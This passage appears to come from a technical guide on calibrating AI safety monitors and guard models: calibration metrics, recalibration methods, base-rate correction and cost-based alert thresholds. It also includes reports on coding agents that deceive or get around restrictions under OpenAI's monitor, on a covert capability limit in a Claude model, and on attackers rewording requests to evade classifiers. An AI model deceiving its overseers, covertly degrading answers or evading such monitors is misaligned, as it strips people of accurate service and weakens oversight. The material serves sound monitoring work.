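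ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |observed shareₘ − average scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in group m and N is the total. For the conjectures, the ECE is 51 percentage points.

Many studies of guard models calculate ECE by comparing the model's confidence in the label it chose with how often that label was right. By this convention, a risk score of 0.03 becomes 97% confidence that the turn is safe. ECE calculated directly from the risk score has the same name, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.

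### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) splits into three parts when cases are grouped by score:

Brier score ≈ uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is π(1 − π), the Brier score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate π. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's average score and its observed share of risky cases. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's observed share and the base rate, so it grows as the score better separates risky cases from safe ones.

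For the conjectures, this gives 0.093 + 0.267 − 0.010 = 0.350. Perfect recalibration would remove the 0.267 and leave 0.083. That is only slightly better than the 0.093 from giving every conjecture the same probability, 10.3%, because recalibration cannot add information that the scores lack.

Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability given to what actually happened). It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If no failure occurs, a score of 0.9 gives a Brier score of 0.81 and a log loss of 2.3, while a score of 0.999 gives 1.0 and 6.9. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 13 guard models. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B had similar Brier scores, 0.127 and 0.119, but their log losses were 1.69 and 0.40. This suggests that Llama Guard 4 made more mistakes with near-certainty.

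### Why ECE can look excellent when failures are rare

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 turns, of which 100 fail, and gives only two different scores:

| Score | Turns | Failures the scores predict | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99,800 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 180 | 20 |

The ECE is 0.998 × 0.0002 + 0.002 × 0.80, or about 0.18 percentage points. It is this low even though a reviewer who receives an alert marked 90% will find a failure only 10% of the time, because the 200 high scores make up just 0.2% of the turns. The Brier score is also small, at 0.0023, but it is worse than the 0.0010 from giving every turn the base rate.

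The operator should therefore report the calibration error separately for scores high enough to matter. In this example, the error is 80 percentage points for scores of 0.90.

Bins that each hold the same number of turns are often better than bins of equal width, which can leave almost no turns at the top. Here, equal-count bins work better if they divide only the 200 high scores, for example into four bins of 50 turns. Ten equal-count bins across all the traffic would hide the problem, because the top bin would mix those 200 turns with 9,800 ordinary ones. Its average score would be 1.9% and its failure rate about 0.3%.

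Each observed share also needs an uncertainty interval. With 20 failures in 200 turns, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 15%, and with one failure in ten turns, from 2% to 40%. Turns from the same conversation tend to fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger than these ranges. A common way to account for this is to resample whole conversations at random and measure how much the result varies.

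A model can also have a low ECE and still miss many harmful items. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpense language models and four guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. In traffic where nearly everything is harmless, its overall ECE would fall towards 0.063 without the model catching any more of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B made the opposite error, flagging 85% of the harmless items. Its ECE was 0.730 on harmless items and 0.030 on harmful ones.

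Splitting the ECE this way shows which kind of mistake a model makes, but it isn't a fair test of calibration. If exactly 20% of the turns with a score of 0.20 fail, the score is perfectly calibrated. But it looks miscalibrated when only the failed turns are counted, because the monitor gave each of them an 80% chance of being safe.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

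The first two methods work with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −6.9 for 0.001.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the raw score p by one number, T, and converts the result back into a probability q:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

The operator picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled turns. If T is 3, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.76 and a score of 0.03 becomes 0.24. The method always leaves 0.5 unchanged and assumes that scores are too extreme by the same factor in both directions. That assumption is a poor fit when failures are rare, because a T of 3 learned on a balanced test set would raise an ordinary turn's score from 0.001 to 0.09.

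Platt scaling fits two numbers:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The slope a plays the same role as 1/T, and b shifts all the scores up or down together. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling can therefore correct a score that is too high everywhere. It assumes that the log-odds of failure rise linearly with the log-odds of the score.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the labelled turns by score and merges neighbours wherever the failure rate falls as the score rises. Suppose six turns, from the lowest score to the highest, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 is a failure. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method gives both their average, and the new probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Isotonic regression can fit curves that Platt scaling cannot, but in this example it assigns the top two turns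 a failure probability of 1 based on only two failures. It also creates ties, which can change the AUROC. The other two methods preserve the order of the scores if a is positive.

The number of labelled failures, rather than the number of labelled turns, limits all three methods. When failures are rare, chance alone can make the overall level of the probabilities wrong by a factor of about e^(2/√n), where n is the number of failures. This factor is 1.9 with 10 failures, 1.5 with 25 and 1.2 with 100. Platt scaling also needs failures at a range of scores to estimate the slope. Isotonic regression needs enough failures for every step of its curve, so five steps, each accurate to within a factor of 1.5, would need about 25 failures each, or 125 in total.

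If one turn in 1,000 fails, finding 25 failures by random sampling requires labelling about 25,000 turns. The weighted sampling that Williams and colleagues suggest for measuring rare failures reduces the amount of labelling, but the calibration fit also has to use the sampling weights.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared these methods on small amounts of data. Eight small judge models estimated the probability that answers were correct, across eight subjects including mathematics, programming and summarisation. The researchers fitted each method on 24 labelled answers from one subject and tested it on another. They also fitted it on 16 answers from the new subject. Without recalibration, the average Brier score was 0.414.

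| Method | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Share of tests made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24, old subject | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 24, old subject | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24, old subject | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | 16, new subject | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16, new subject | −0.136 | 12% |

Calibrating on 16 labels from the new subject worked better than calibrating on 24 from the old one. Platt scaling did worse than temperature scaling partly because its slope fell almost to zero in a fifth of the fits to the old subject, which gave every answer nearly the same probability. This happened in subjects where the share of correct answers was very high or very low. A monitor would have the same problem when failures are rare, and 16 random turns from ordinary traffic would probably contain no failures.

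### Correcting for a new base rate

Scores from monitors trained on balanced data, such as the FIBS probes and RECAST, are too high for ordinary traffic even if they are calibrated on that data. Bayes' rule gives the correction. At any score,

odds of failure = (share of failing turns with this score / share of safe turns with this score) × π / (1 − π)

If only the base rate changes, from π₀ to π₁, the fraction in brackets stays the same. Dividing the new equation by the old one removes it:

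new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

A score of 0.9 from a model trained on balanced data corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and the base-rate odds in that data are 1 to 1. If one case in 1,000 fails where the model is used, the base-rate odds there are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are then 9 to 999, which is a probability of 9/1,008, or about 0.9%.

| Score on balanced data | Probability if 1 in 100 fails | Probability if 1 in 1,000 fails |
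|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

This is Platt scaling with the slope a fixed at 1 and the intercept b set by the base rates instead of by labelled turns. It doesn't change the ranking of the scores. For a move from balanced data to one failure in 1,000, b is −6.9.

A well-known version of the correction comes from research on rare events such as card fraud. Fraud is so rare that analysts often discard most of the legitimate transactions before training, which they call undersampling. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) credits Dal Pozzolo and colleagues with establishing that undersampling harms calibration. Their 2015 correction uses β, the share of legitimate cases that the analyst kept. Keeping only that share makes the odds of fraud 1/β times too high, so the correction multiplies them by β. If pₛ is the score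 from the undersampled data, the corrected probability is

p = βpₛ / (βpₛ − pₛ + 1)

To balance data in which one case in 1,000 is fraudulent, an analyst keeps one legitimate case in 999. Correcting for the true base rate then turns a score of 0.9 into a probability of 0.9%, as before. The general rule is older, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a version in 2002 that also estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores.

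### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the score was calibrated on the training data. Suppose that turns scored 0.999 on balanced data actually fail 90% of the time. The correction would give them a 50% probability of failure in the new traffic, when the true figure is 0.9%. Alerts come from high scores, where a small error in the original probability can become much larger after the correction, so the operator has to recalibrate on the balanced data before changing the base rate.

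The correction also fails with some training methods. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found it unsuitable for random forests trained on undersampled data, although Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had used it on a random forest. It also fails after SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* explains that SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are. Platt scaling does not always work either. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) show that it may be appropriate if it would also have worked on a model trained on all the data.

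For conversation monitors, the most likely problem is that test turns differ from those in live traffic, since safe turns in a test often involve much more pushback. When Afrin and Shihab changed only the base rate, the 2002 method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and supplying the true base rates lowered it to 0.173. But when they moved the judges to a new subject, the same method raised the Brier score by 0.023 on average and made results worse in 49% of the tests.

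They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in new traffic without either labels from it or an assumption about how it differs from the old. If all the new turns look identical, the unlabelled data would be the same whether a quarter or three quarters of them fail. Any method would therefore give the same probability in both cases, and it would be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them.

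The new base rate is also uncertain. When failures are rare, all but the highest corrected probabilities are almost proportional to it. If the true rate is one in 3,000 instead of one in 1,000, the corrected probability for the score of 0.9 is 0.3%. An error of that size is realistic, since Sheahan and Carroll's estimates from public chats were typically within a factor of about three.

### How well calibrated guard models are

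The October 2024 study by Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). Several models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, assigned most of their labels with more than 90% confidence.

The researchers fitted a temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. This lowered Llama Guard 3's average ECE on replies only slightly, from 24.0% to 22.0%, and raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Fitting the temperature on data from the same source as the test replies worked better. On replies from one dataset, the temperature from the small dataset raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while one fitted on 100 examples from the same source lowered it to 8.6%.

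They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labeled data. It gives the guard model a blank input and divides each label's probability by its probability for the blank input. This improved the average ECE on prompts for five of six models but made it worse on replies for seven of nine.

Hu got much larger gains from temperature scaling than Liu and colleagues did. For the six general-purpose models, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At a temperature of 9, a confidence of 99% becomes 62%. One likely reason for the larger gains is that Hu fitted and tested each temperature on random halves of the same collection, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly applied theirs to new datasets. An operator whose traffic keeps changing is closer to Liu and colleagues' situation.

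Newer guard models can be better classifiers without being better calibrated. These are some of Lek and colleagues' results from September 2026, where AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, measures ranking:

| Guard model | AUPRC | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.8% | 0.33 |
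| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.5% | 0.47 |

Qwen3Guard ranked cases best of all 13 models, but its confidence was less reliable than that of Llama Guard 3, a much weaker classifier. Qwen3Guard also made more mistakes at a confidence above 90% than LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model.

Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming that the text is unsafe and then assuming that it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and the logistic function turns it into a probability. This conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If one text in 1,000 is unsafe, the operator would subtract 6.9 from the score before applying the function.

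Even LLaDA-Guard's average covers a wide range, from 1.9% on one set of replies to 16.0% on one set of prompts. LLaDA-Guard also has to score each text several times for each label, so it needs more computation than a guard model that writes a single word.

### Training a monitor on probabilities

Another option is to give the monitor probabilities to learn from in the first place. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, stopped a model after the first few tokens of a reply, had it finish the reply 16 times and recorded the share of unsafe endings. They then trained a guard model to predict that share from the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written so far. In one test after ten tokens, these were the errors:

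| Monitor | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| The model's own stated risk | 0.152 | 0.169 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.401 | 0.420 |
| Linear probe | 0.548 | 0.638 |

The comparison favours ProbGuard, because it was trained to predict exactly this quantity and the researchers didn't recalibrate the other monitors. Its Brier score is also lower than an ordinary Brier score could be, because it measures the distance from the share of unsafe endings instead of from a single outcome, which removes most of the effect of chance. The prompts in ProbGuard's training data were all harmful, so its probabilities would need correcting for ordinary traffic.

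The same method could estimate the probability of capitulation. A developer could take the boiling-water conversation after turn 7, continue it 16 times with a simulated user and count how often the model gives in. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely the simulated user resembles real users.

### Probabilities and ratings from judges

Most of the evidence on judges concerns whether an answer is correct or better than another, so it bears only indirectly on capitulation. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by having them choose the correct answer from each of 350 pairs and state their confidence. The ECE ranged from 12% to 74%. GPT-4o chose correctly half the time, and its ECE was 39% for stated confidence, 45% for token probabilities and 47% when the researchers asked ten times and counted votes.

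Stated probabilities also did better than token probabilities in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), which tested a judge on 490 pairs of answers. When the judge stated a probability above 80% that the first answer was better, those probabilities averaged 88% and the first answer won 76% of the time. Token probabilities above 80% averaged 98%, but the first answer won only 61% of the time. Averaged over five bins, the error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. The study suggests that token probabilities reflect the judge's confidence after it has committed to an answer.

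Hu found the same pattern when models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. This stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every general-purpose model. However, token probabilities were better at identifying decisions likely to be wrong. An operator who can see both should probably recalibrate the token probabilities, because recalibration can correct values that are too high or too low but can't improve how well stated confidence ranks decisions.

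Quality ratings from 1 to 10 can also cluster near the top of the scale and change when repeated. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges gave most good answers more than 8 and bad answers only slightly less, so ties were common. When the same judge rated the same answer ten times, at least 20% of the ratings differed from the most frequent one. To turn ratings into probabilities, the operator can label a sample of turns for each rating and use the share that failed as the probability. If 30 of 600 turns with a rating of 8 were failures, a rating of 8 means a 5% probability of failure.

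*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, although two models had better Brier scores than a human tester on multiple-choice questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90–100% confidence for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. If a judge gives nearly every turn the same score, recalibration can only replace that score with the base rate. Small models trained for one narrow task can do better. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model that checks answers against a reference was close to calibrated after temperature scaling with a T of only 1.75.

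Overconfidence is especially harmful in a cascade because the first judge can pass a harmful reply as safe with such high confidence that the reply isn't sent on to the next stage. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) calls these cases "confident misses". To find out how common they are, reviewers have to check some of the replies that the judge scored with high confidence. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) recommends checking at least 10% of replies in safety tests of small models. Across the 12 models in that study, the safety classifier's average confidence correlated only weakly (0.31) with its agreement with the rechecked labels, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

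### Calibration within groups

A score can be calibrated overall and wrong for every group of conversations. Suppose a monitor gives 100,000 turns a score of 2%:

| Subject | Turns | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 80,000 | 400 | 0.5% |
| Relationships | 20,000 | 1,600 | 8% |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |

The score is four times too high for turns about software and four times too low for turns about relationships, where most of the failures are, but the reliability diagram for all the turns together would look perfect.

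The same error can occur with the turn number. In the SPINE runs, the risk of collapse was much higher in the first ten turns than later, so a score that ignored the turn number would be too low early on and too high later.

Calibration can also depend on which model wrote the replies. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's ECE on responses to attacks was 9.2% when the replies came from Qwen and 37.3% when they came from Koala. Each figure is based on only about 60 replies, so part of the difference may be chance. There is less evidence on whether calibration depends on language, because Hu tested only in English, as did Afrin and Shihab. A monitor could misclassify ordinary politeness in another language as giving in.

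The simplest remedy is to fit Platt scaling with one slope for all turns and a separate intercept, b, for each group, but this requires many labelled failures. Ten subjects, five languages and three ranges of turn number make 150 groups, so even 300 labelled failures would average two per group.

An operator can correct small groups only partly. If the scores predict E failures in a group and O occur, the operator multiplies the group's odds by (O + k) / (E + k) instead of O / E. The larger k is, the more evidence it takes to move a group away from the overall calibration. With k = 10, a group with four failures where the scores predicted two gets a factor of 1.17. A group with 400 where the scores predicted 200 gets 1.95, close to the full correction of 2.

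## Where to set the threshold and what errors cost

A calibrated probability gives the chance of a failure, but the operator still has to decide how high that chance must be to justify a response. That depends on how bad a missed failure would be compared with a false alarm.

### The cost-based threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the basic rule: work out the expected cost of each option from the probabilities and choose the lowest. Let p be the probability of failure, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the system acts, it makes a mistake only when there is no failure, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

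p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. About 99 in 100 alerts right at the threshold are false, but raising them is still reasonable because the one true alert prevents about as much harm as the false ones cause. An operator who wants every alert to be more likely true than false is using a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

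This version treats correct decisions as free. Real responses cost something even when the alert is true, and they don't always work. Suppose a response costs A each time, a failure does harm H, and the response prevents a share e of that harm. Acting then has an expected cost of A + p(1 − e)H, compared with pH for doing nothing, so the system should act when

p > A / (e × H)

Halving a response's effectiveness doubles the probability required to justify it. If A is larger than e × H, the threshold is above 100%, so no score can justify the response. An example is calling the police because a user asked about the boiling point of water.

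### What a miscalibrated score does to the rule

These formulas don't include the base rate because a calibrated probability already reflects it, but a raw score may not. Suppose an operator applies the 1% threshold to a probe trained on balanced data, in traffic where one turn in 1,000 fails. A raw score of 1% then corresponds to a true probability of about one in 100,000, so the operator is in effect treating a miss as about 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. To act at a true probability of 1%, the operator would need a raw threshold of about 91%.

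Scores that are too low cause the opposite mistake. If turns with a score of 0.5% actually fail 3% of the time, they fall below a 1% threshold and are ignored. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 100, ignoring one of these turns has an expected loss of 3, compared with 0.97 for acting on it.

A score that is calibrated overall can still lead to poor decisions. For example, the monitor that gave all 100,000 turns a score of 2% would raise an alert on every turn at a 1% threshold, and the 98,000 false alarms would cost 98,000 units. The failure rate was actually 0.5% for software and 8% for relationships, so with separate probabilities for the two subjects, the system would raise alerts only on relationship turns. The false alarms would then cost 18,400 units and the 400 missed software failures 40,000, for a total of 58,400.

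### A million turns a day under different rules

Operators often choose thresholds without stating any costs. They may cap the false-positive rate, maximise F1, minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, or flag only as many cases as their reviewers can read. To compare these rules, suppose a service handles a million turns a day, of which 1,000 fail, and its monitor gives calibrated probabilities at seven levels:

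| Probability of failure | Turns per day | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 250 | 150 |
| 30% | 500 | 150 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| 3% | 5,000 | 150 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 100 |
| about 0.005% | 962,250 | 50 |

The next table applies each rule to this traffic. The total cost counts 1 unit for a false alarm and 100 for a miss, so flagging nothing would give a total of 100,000. The last column gives the range of cost ratios for which the rule's threshold would have the lowest total cost.

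| Rule | Lowest probability that raises an alert | Alerts per day | Failures caught | Total cost | Cheapest if a miss costs this many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review budget of 250 alerts | 60% | 250 | 150 | 85,100 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Best F1 | 30% | 750 | 300 | 70,450 | 2.3 to 9 |
| False-positive rate of at most 1% | 3% | 7,750 | 650 | 42,100 | 32 to 49 |
| Cost-based, 100 to 1 | 2% | 17,750 | 850 | 31,900 | 49 to 199 |
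| Weighted error, equal weights | 0.5% | 37,750 | 950 | 41,800 | 199 to about 19,000 |

Every rule for setting the threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if the operator never made one. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 here implies that a miss is only a few times worse. F1 equals twice the number of true alerts divided by the sum of alerts and failures, so flagging another turn with failure probability p improves F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The best F1 in this example is 0.34, which puts the threshold at 17%. A worse monitor would have a lower best F1 and therefore a lower threshold, even if misses and false alarms did the same harm as before.

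Weighting the miss rate and the false-positive rate equally makes one miss count as much as 999 false alarms, because there are 999 times as many safe turns as failures. One percentage point of the miss rate is 10 turns, while one percentage point of the false-positive rate is 9,990. Giving the false-positive rate ten times the weight, much as Kramár and colleagues did for ordinary traffic, lowers the ratio to about 100 false alarms per miss, which gives the same threshold as the cost-based rule. If one turn in 100 failed, however, the same weights would imply a ratio of about 10.

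A cap on the false-positive rate has a similar problem. If failures became ten times rarer, the 1% rule would still raise about 7,200 alerts a day, and only 65 of them would be correct. With updated probabilities, the cost-based rule would cut its alerts from 17,750 to about 2,300.

The review budget is the only one of these rules that accounts for how many alerts people can review. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, 250 alerts a day need about five full-time reviewers and 17,750 need 370. If a miss is really 100 times as bad as spending ten minutes on a review, the company should hire all 370. If it can't, people should review the alerts with the highest probabilities and software should handle the rest.

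The estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm only needs to be roughly right. If an operator sets the threshold assuming a miss is 100 times as bad, and it is actually 50 times as bad, that threshold is still the best one. If a miss is actually 200 times as bad, the total harm from errors is within 0.3% of the minimum. But if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the total harm is 1.9 times the minimum when a miss is really 1,000 times as bad, and 2.5 times the minimum when it is 10 times as bad. An operator who is unsure whether a miss is 10 or 1,000 times as bad would therefore gain more from studying the harm misses do than from refining the threshold.

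### Graded responses

A system can have several thresholds, with mild responses at low probabilities and drastic ones at high probabilities. To choose between two responses, the operator compares the extra cost of the stronger one with the extra harm it would prevent. If the milder response costs A₁ and prevents a share e₁ of the harm, and the stronger one costs A₂ and prevents e₂, the stronger one is better when

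p > (A₂ − A₁) / ((e₂ − e₁) × H)

With invented costs and a harm of 100 units, six responses might look like this:

| Response | Cost each time | Share of harm prevented | Best response above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the turn for later study | 0.001 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ask a second monitor | 0.05 | 15% | 0.35% |
| Steer the reply with an added instruction | 0.25 | 25% | 2% |
| Switch to a safer model | 1 | 40% | 5% |
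| Interrupt the user | 10 | 85% | 20% |
| Tell a person outside the conversation | 500 | 95% | never |

Adding a second monitor turns the system into a cascade. The figures for that monitor include the effects of any action its verdict leads to. Running it is wasteful on turns where the system would respond the same way whatever the verdict.

The thresholds are inversely proportional to the harm. If a false belief about boiling water does only 1 unit of harm, each threshold is 100 times higher. In that conversation, the system would log turns 4 and 5, run a second monitor from turn 6 onwards, and never steer, switch or interrupt on the first monitor's score alone. If the harm is 100,000 units because someone's life may be in danger, interrupting is justified above 0.02% and alerting an outside person above 4.9%.

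That last figure would mean that, among people reported right at the threshold, 19 in 20 posed no threat. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must think a wrongful report costs far more than 500 units. Requiring at least even odds of a threat before reporting implies a cost of about 5,000. Working backwards from an acceptable threshold is often easier than naming a cost directly.

OpenAI already uses graded responses to signs of violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced on October 30 that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats contained warning signs, and could end a chat that fixated on violence. If ChatGPT ended several of a user's chats, OpenAI might pause the account. The company also bans accounts that break its rules on violence, and it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the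 third quarter of 2026. It did not publish its thresholds, define the warning signs or say how many chats it expected to end.

Gizmodo reported that OpenAI sends flagged threats to human reviewers, who can refer a case to the police if they find an imminent danger to others. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so 200 referrals a quarter is about one for every five million users. Reports about child exploitation are far more common, with OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page listing 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. The two numbers don't show which threshold is lower, because the underlying events differ in frequency and US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find.

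### Claude Fable 5 and interrupted work

Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms when it released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Classifiers check every request. If they flag one as related to cyberattacks or biology, it goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

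The 5% is not a false-positive rate, because Anthropic's guide for developers describes a fallback on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. A harmless question about cells can therefore be correctly identified as biology and still be a false alarm about danger. The share of needless interruptions is probably still very high. If the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 contained a real attempt at misuse, at most one in 40 of the affected sessions would have been dangerous.

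Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the classifiers block although Anthropic knows most of them are harmless. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, partly because attackers reword their requests to get past classifiers. With a wide margin, requests that get through because rewording slightly lowered their scores were probably harmless anyway. Setting the threshold low therefore compensates for attackers' ability to lower their scores, which a calibration test on ordinary traffic would not reveal.

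The fallback also makes each false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Under the cost-based rule, this is a good reason to set a low threshold. False alarms do more harm to people who work entirely in biology or computer security, because they are interrupted repeatedly.

A few days after the release, one miss led to Fable 5 being suspended for almost three weeks, although the direct harm was apparently small. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. By the company's own account, the method gave access only to routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do.

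Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how much more often, so users cannot judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. In a later help page covering Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it is still working to reduce the safeguards' false positives.

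### Hidden responses and lost trust

Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 300 turns a day in a service that handles a million. Researchers found the policy in the model's 319-page system card, and within hours many were objecting publicly, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. The company apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible.

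Once users learn that a safeguard can respond without telling them, anyone who gets a poor answer has reason to wonder whether a classifier caused it. The harm therefore spreads well beyond the 0.03%, and multiplying the number of false alarms by a fixed harm per alarm leaves out this wider effect. A hidden response appears to do very little harm because users do not complain about what they cannot see. Hiding it also deprives the developer of useful labels, because users who know that a safeguard has interrupted them can report the mistake.

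Steering a reply is often invisible too, and it can make the model worse in ways that counting alerts does not reveal, as the FIGS tests of an accuracy instruction showed. Little direct evidence exists on how evasive a model becomes when a live monitor triggers such instructions, so an operator would have to measure the quality of steered replies in both harmless and failing conversations.

### Reviewers, privacy and wrongful reports

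OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents sends people very few alerts. After an employee's session with a coding agent ends, GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and assigns a severity level within 30 minutes (Shapiro, 2026, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*).

The monitor raised roughly 1,000 alerts in its first five months, or about seven a day, which a small team could investigate thoroughly. It read tens of millions of sessions in that time. If the total was 20 million, it raised one alert per 20,000 sessions, or 50 per million, compared with 250 per million turns under the review budget in the worked example. Because a session can contain many turns, the monitor's alert rate per turn is even lower.

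The agents may have misbehaved much more often than the low number of escalations suggests. OpenAI classes deception, concealed uncertainty and getting around restrictions as "common", which it defines as less than 1% of traffic each. If one session in 1,000 involved deception, that would be 20,000 sessions, twenty times the number of escalations. The monitor must therefore have rated most minor cases below the level that triggers human review. That is sensible if they do little harm, but OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently estimate how many failures the monitor misses.

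The monitor also runs after the session, so a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt anyone's work. OpenAI plans to have it block dangerous actions before they happen. A false alarm would then stop a legitimate task, and a correct alarm would prevent harm that a later review could only discover. Both costs in the formula would change, so the old threshold might no longer be right.

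Human review takes time and also reduces users' privacy, a harm that doesn't appear in the operator's accounts. In the worked example, with 250 alerts a day, reviewers would read 100 turns a day in which nothing had gone wrong, or about 36,500 a year. If they reviewed every alert from the cost-based threshold, they would read about 6.2 million such turns a year.

The stakes are highest when a conversation goes to the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Florida deputies arrested a woman at home after Anthropic passed on a Claude chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. According to an arrest report cited in *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026), Claude's safety systems flagged the chat and a person then reviewed it. Anthropic had not confirmed the case. *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and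 South Korean police* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that police in South Korea visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude, and found no dangerous materials.

The South Korean alert was correct if the score was meant to predict threats, but probably false if it was meant to predict whether a person was preparing an attack. An operator who fits a score to threats but sets the threshold according to the harm attacks cause will make far too many reports, because most people who write something threatening never act on it.

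### The tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects signs of suicide, self-harm, an eating disorder or violence. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested these alerts between July and September. It comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families. Testers opened more than a dozen accounts, linked each one to a parent, and played four invented teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

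Two accounts that the institute used for weeks of wider testing did produce alerts. The first received 990 prompts and triggered two alerts, which arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The second received 450 prompts and also triggered two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

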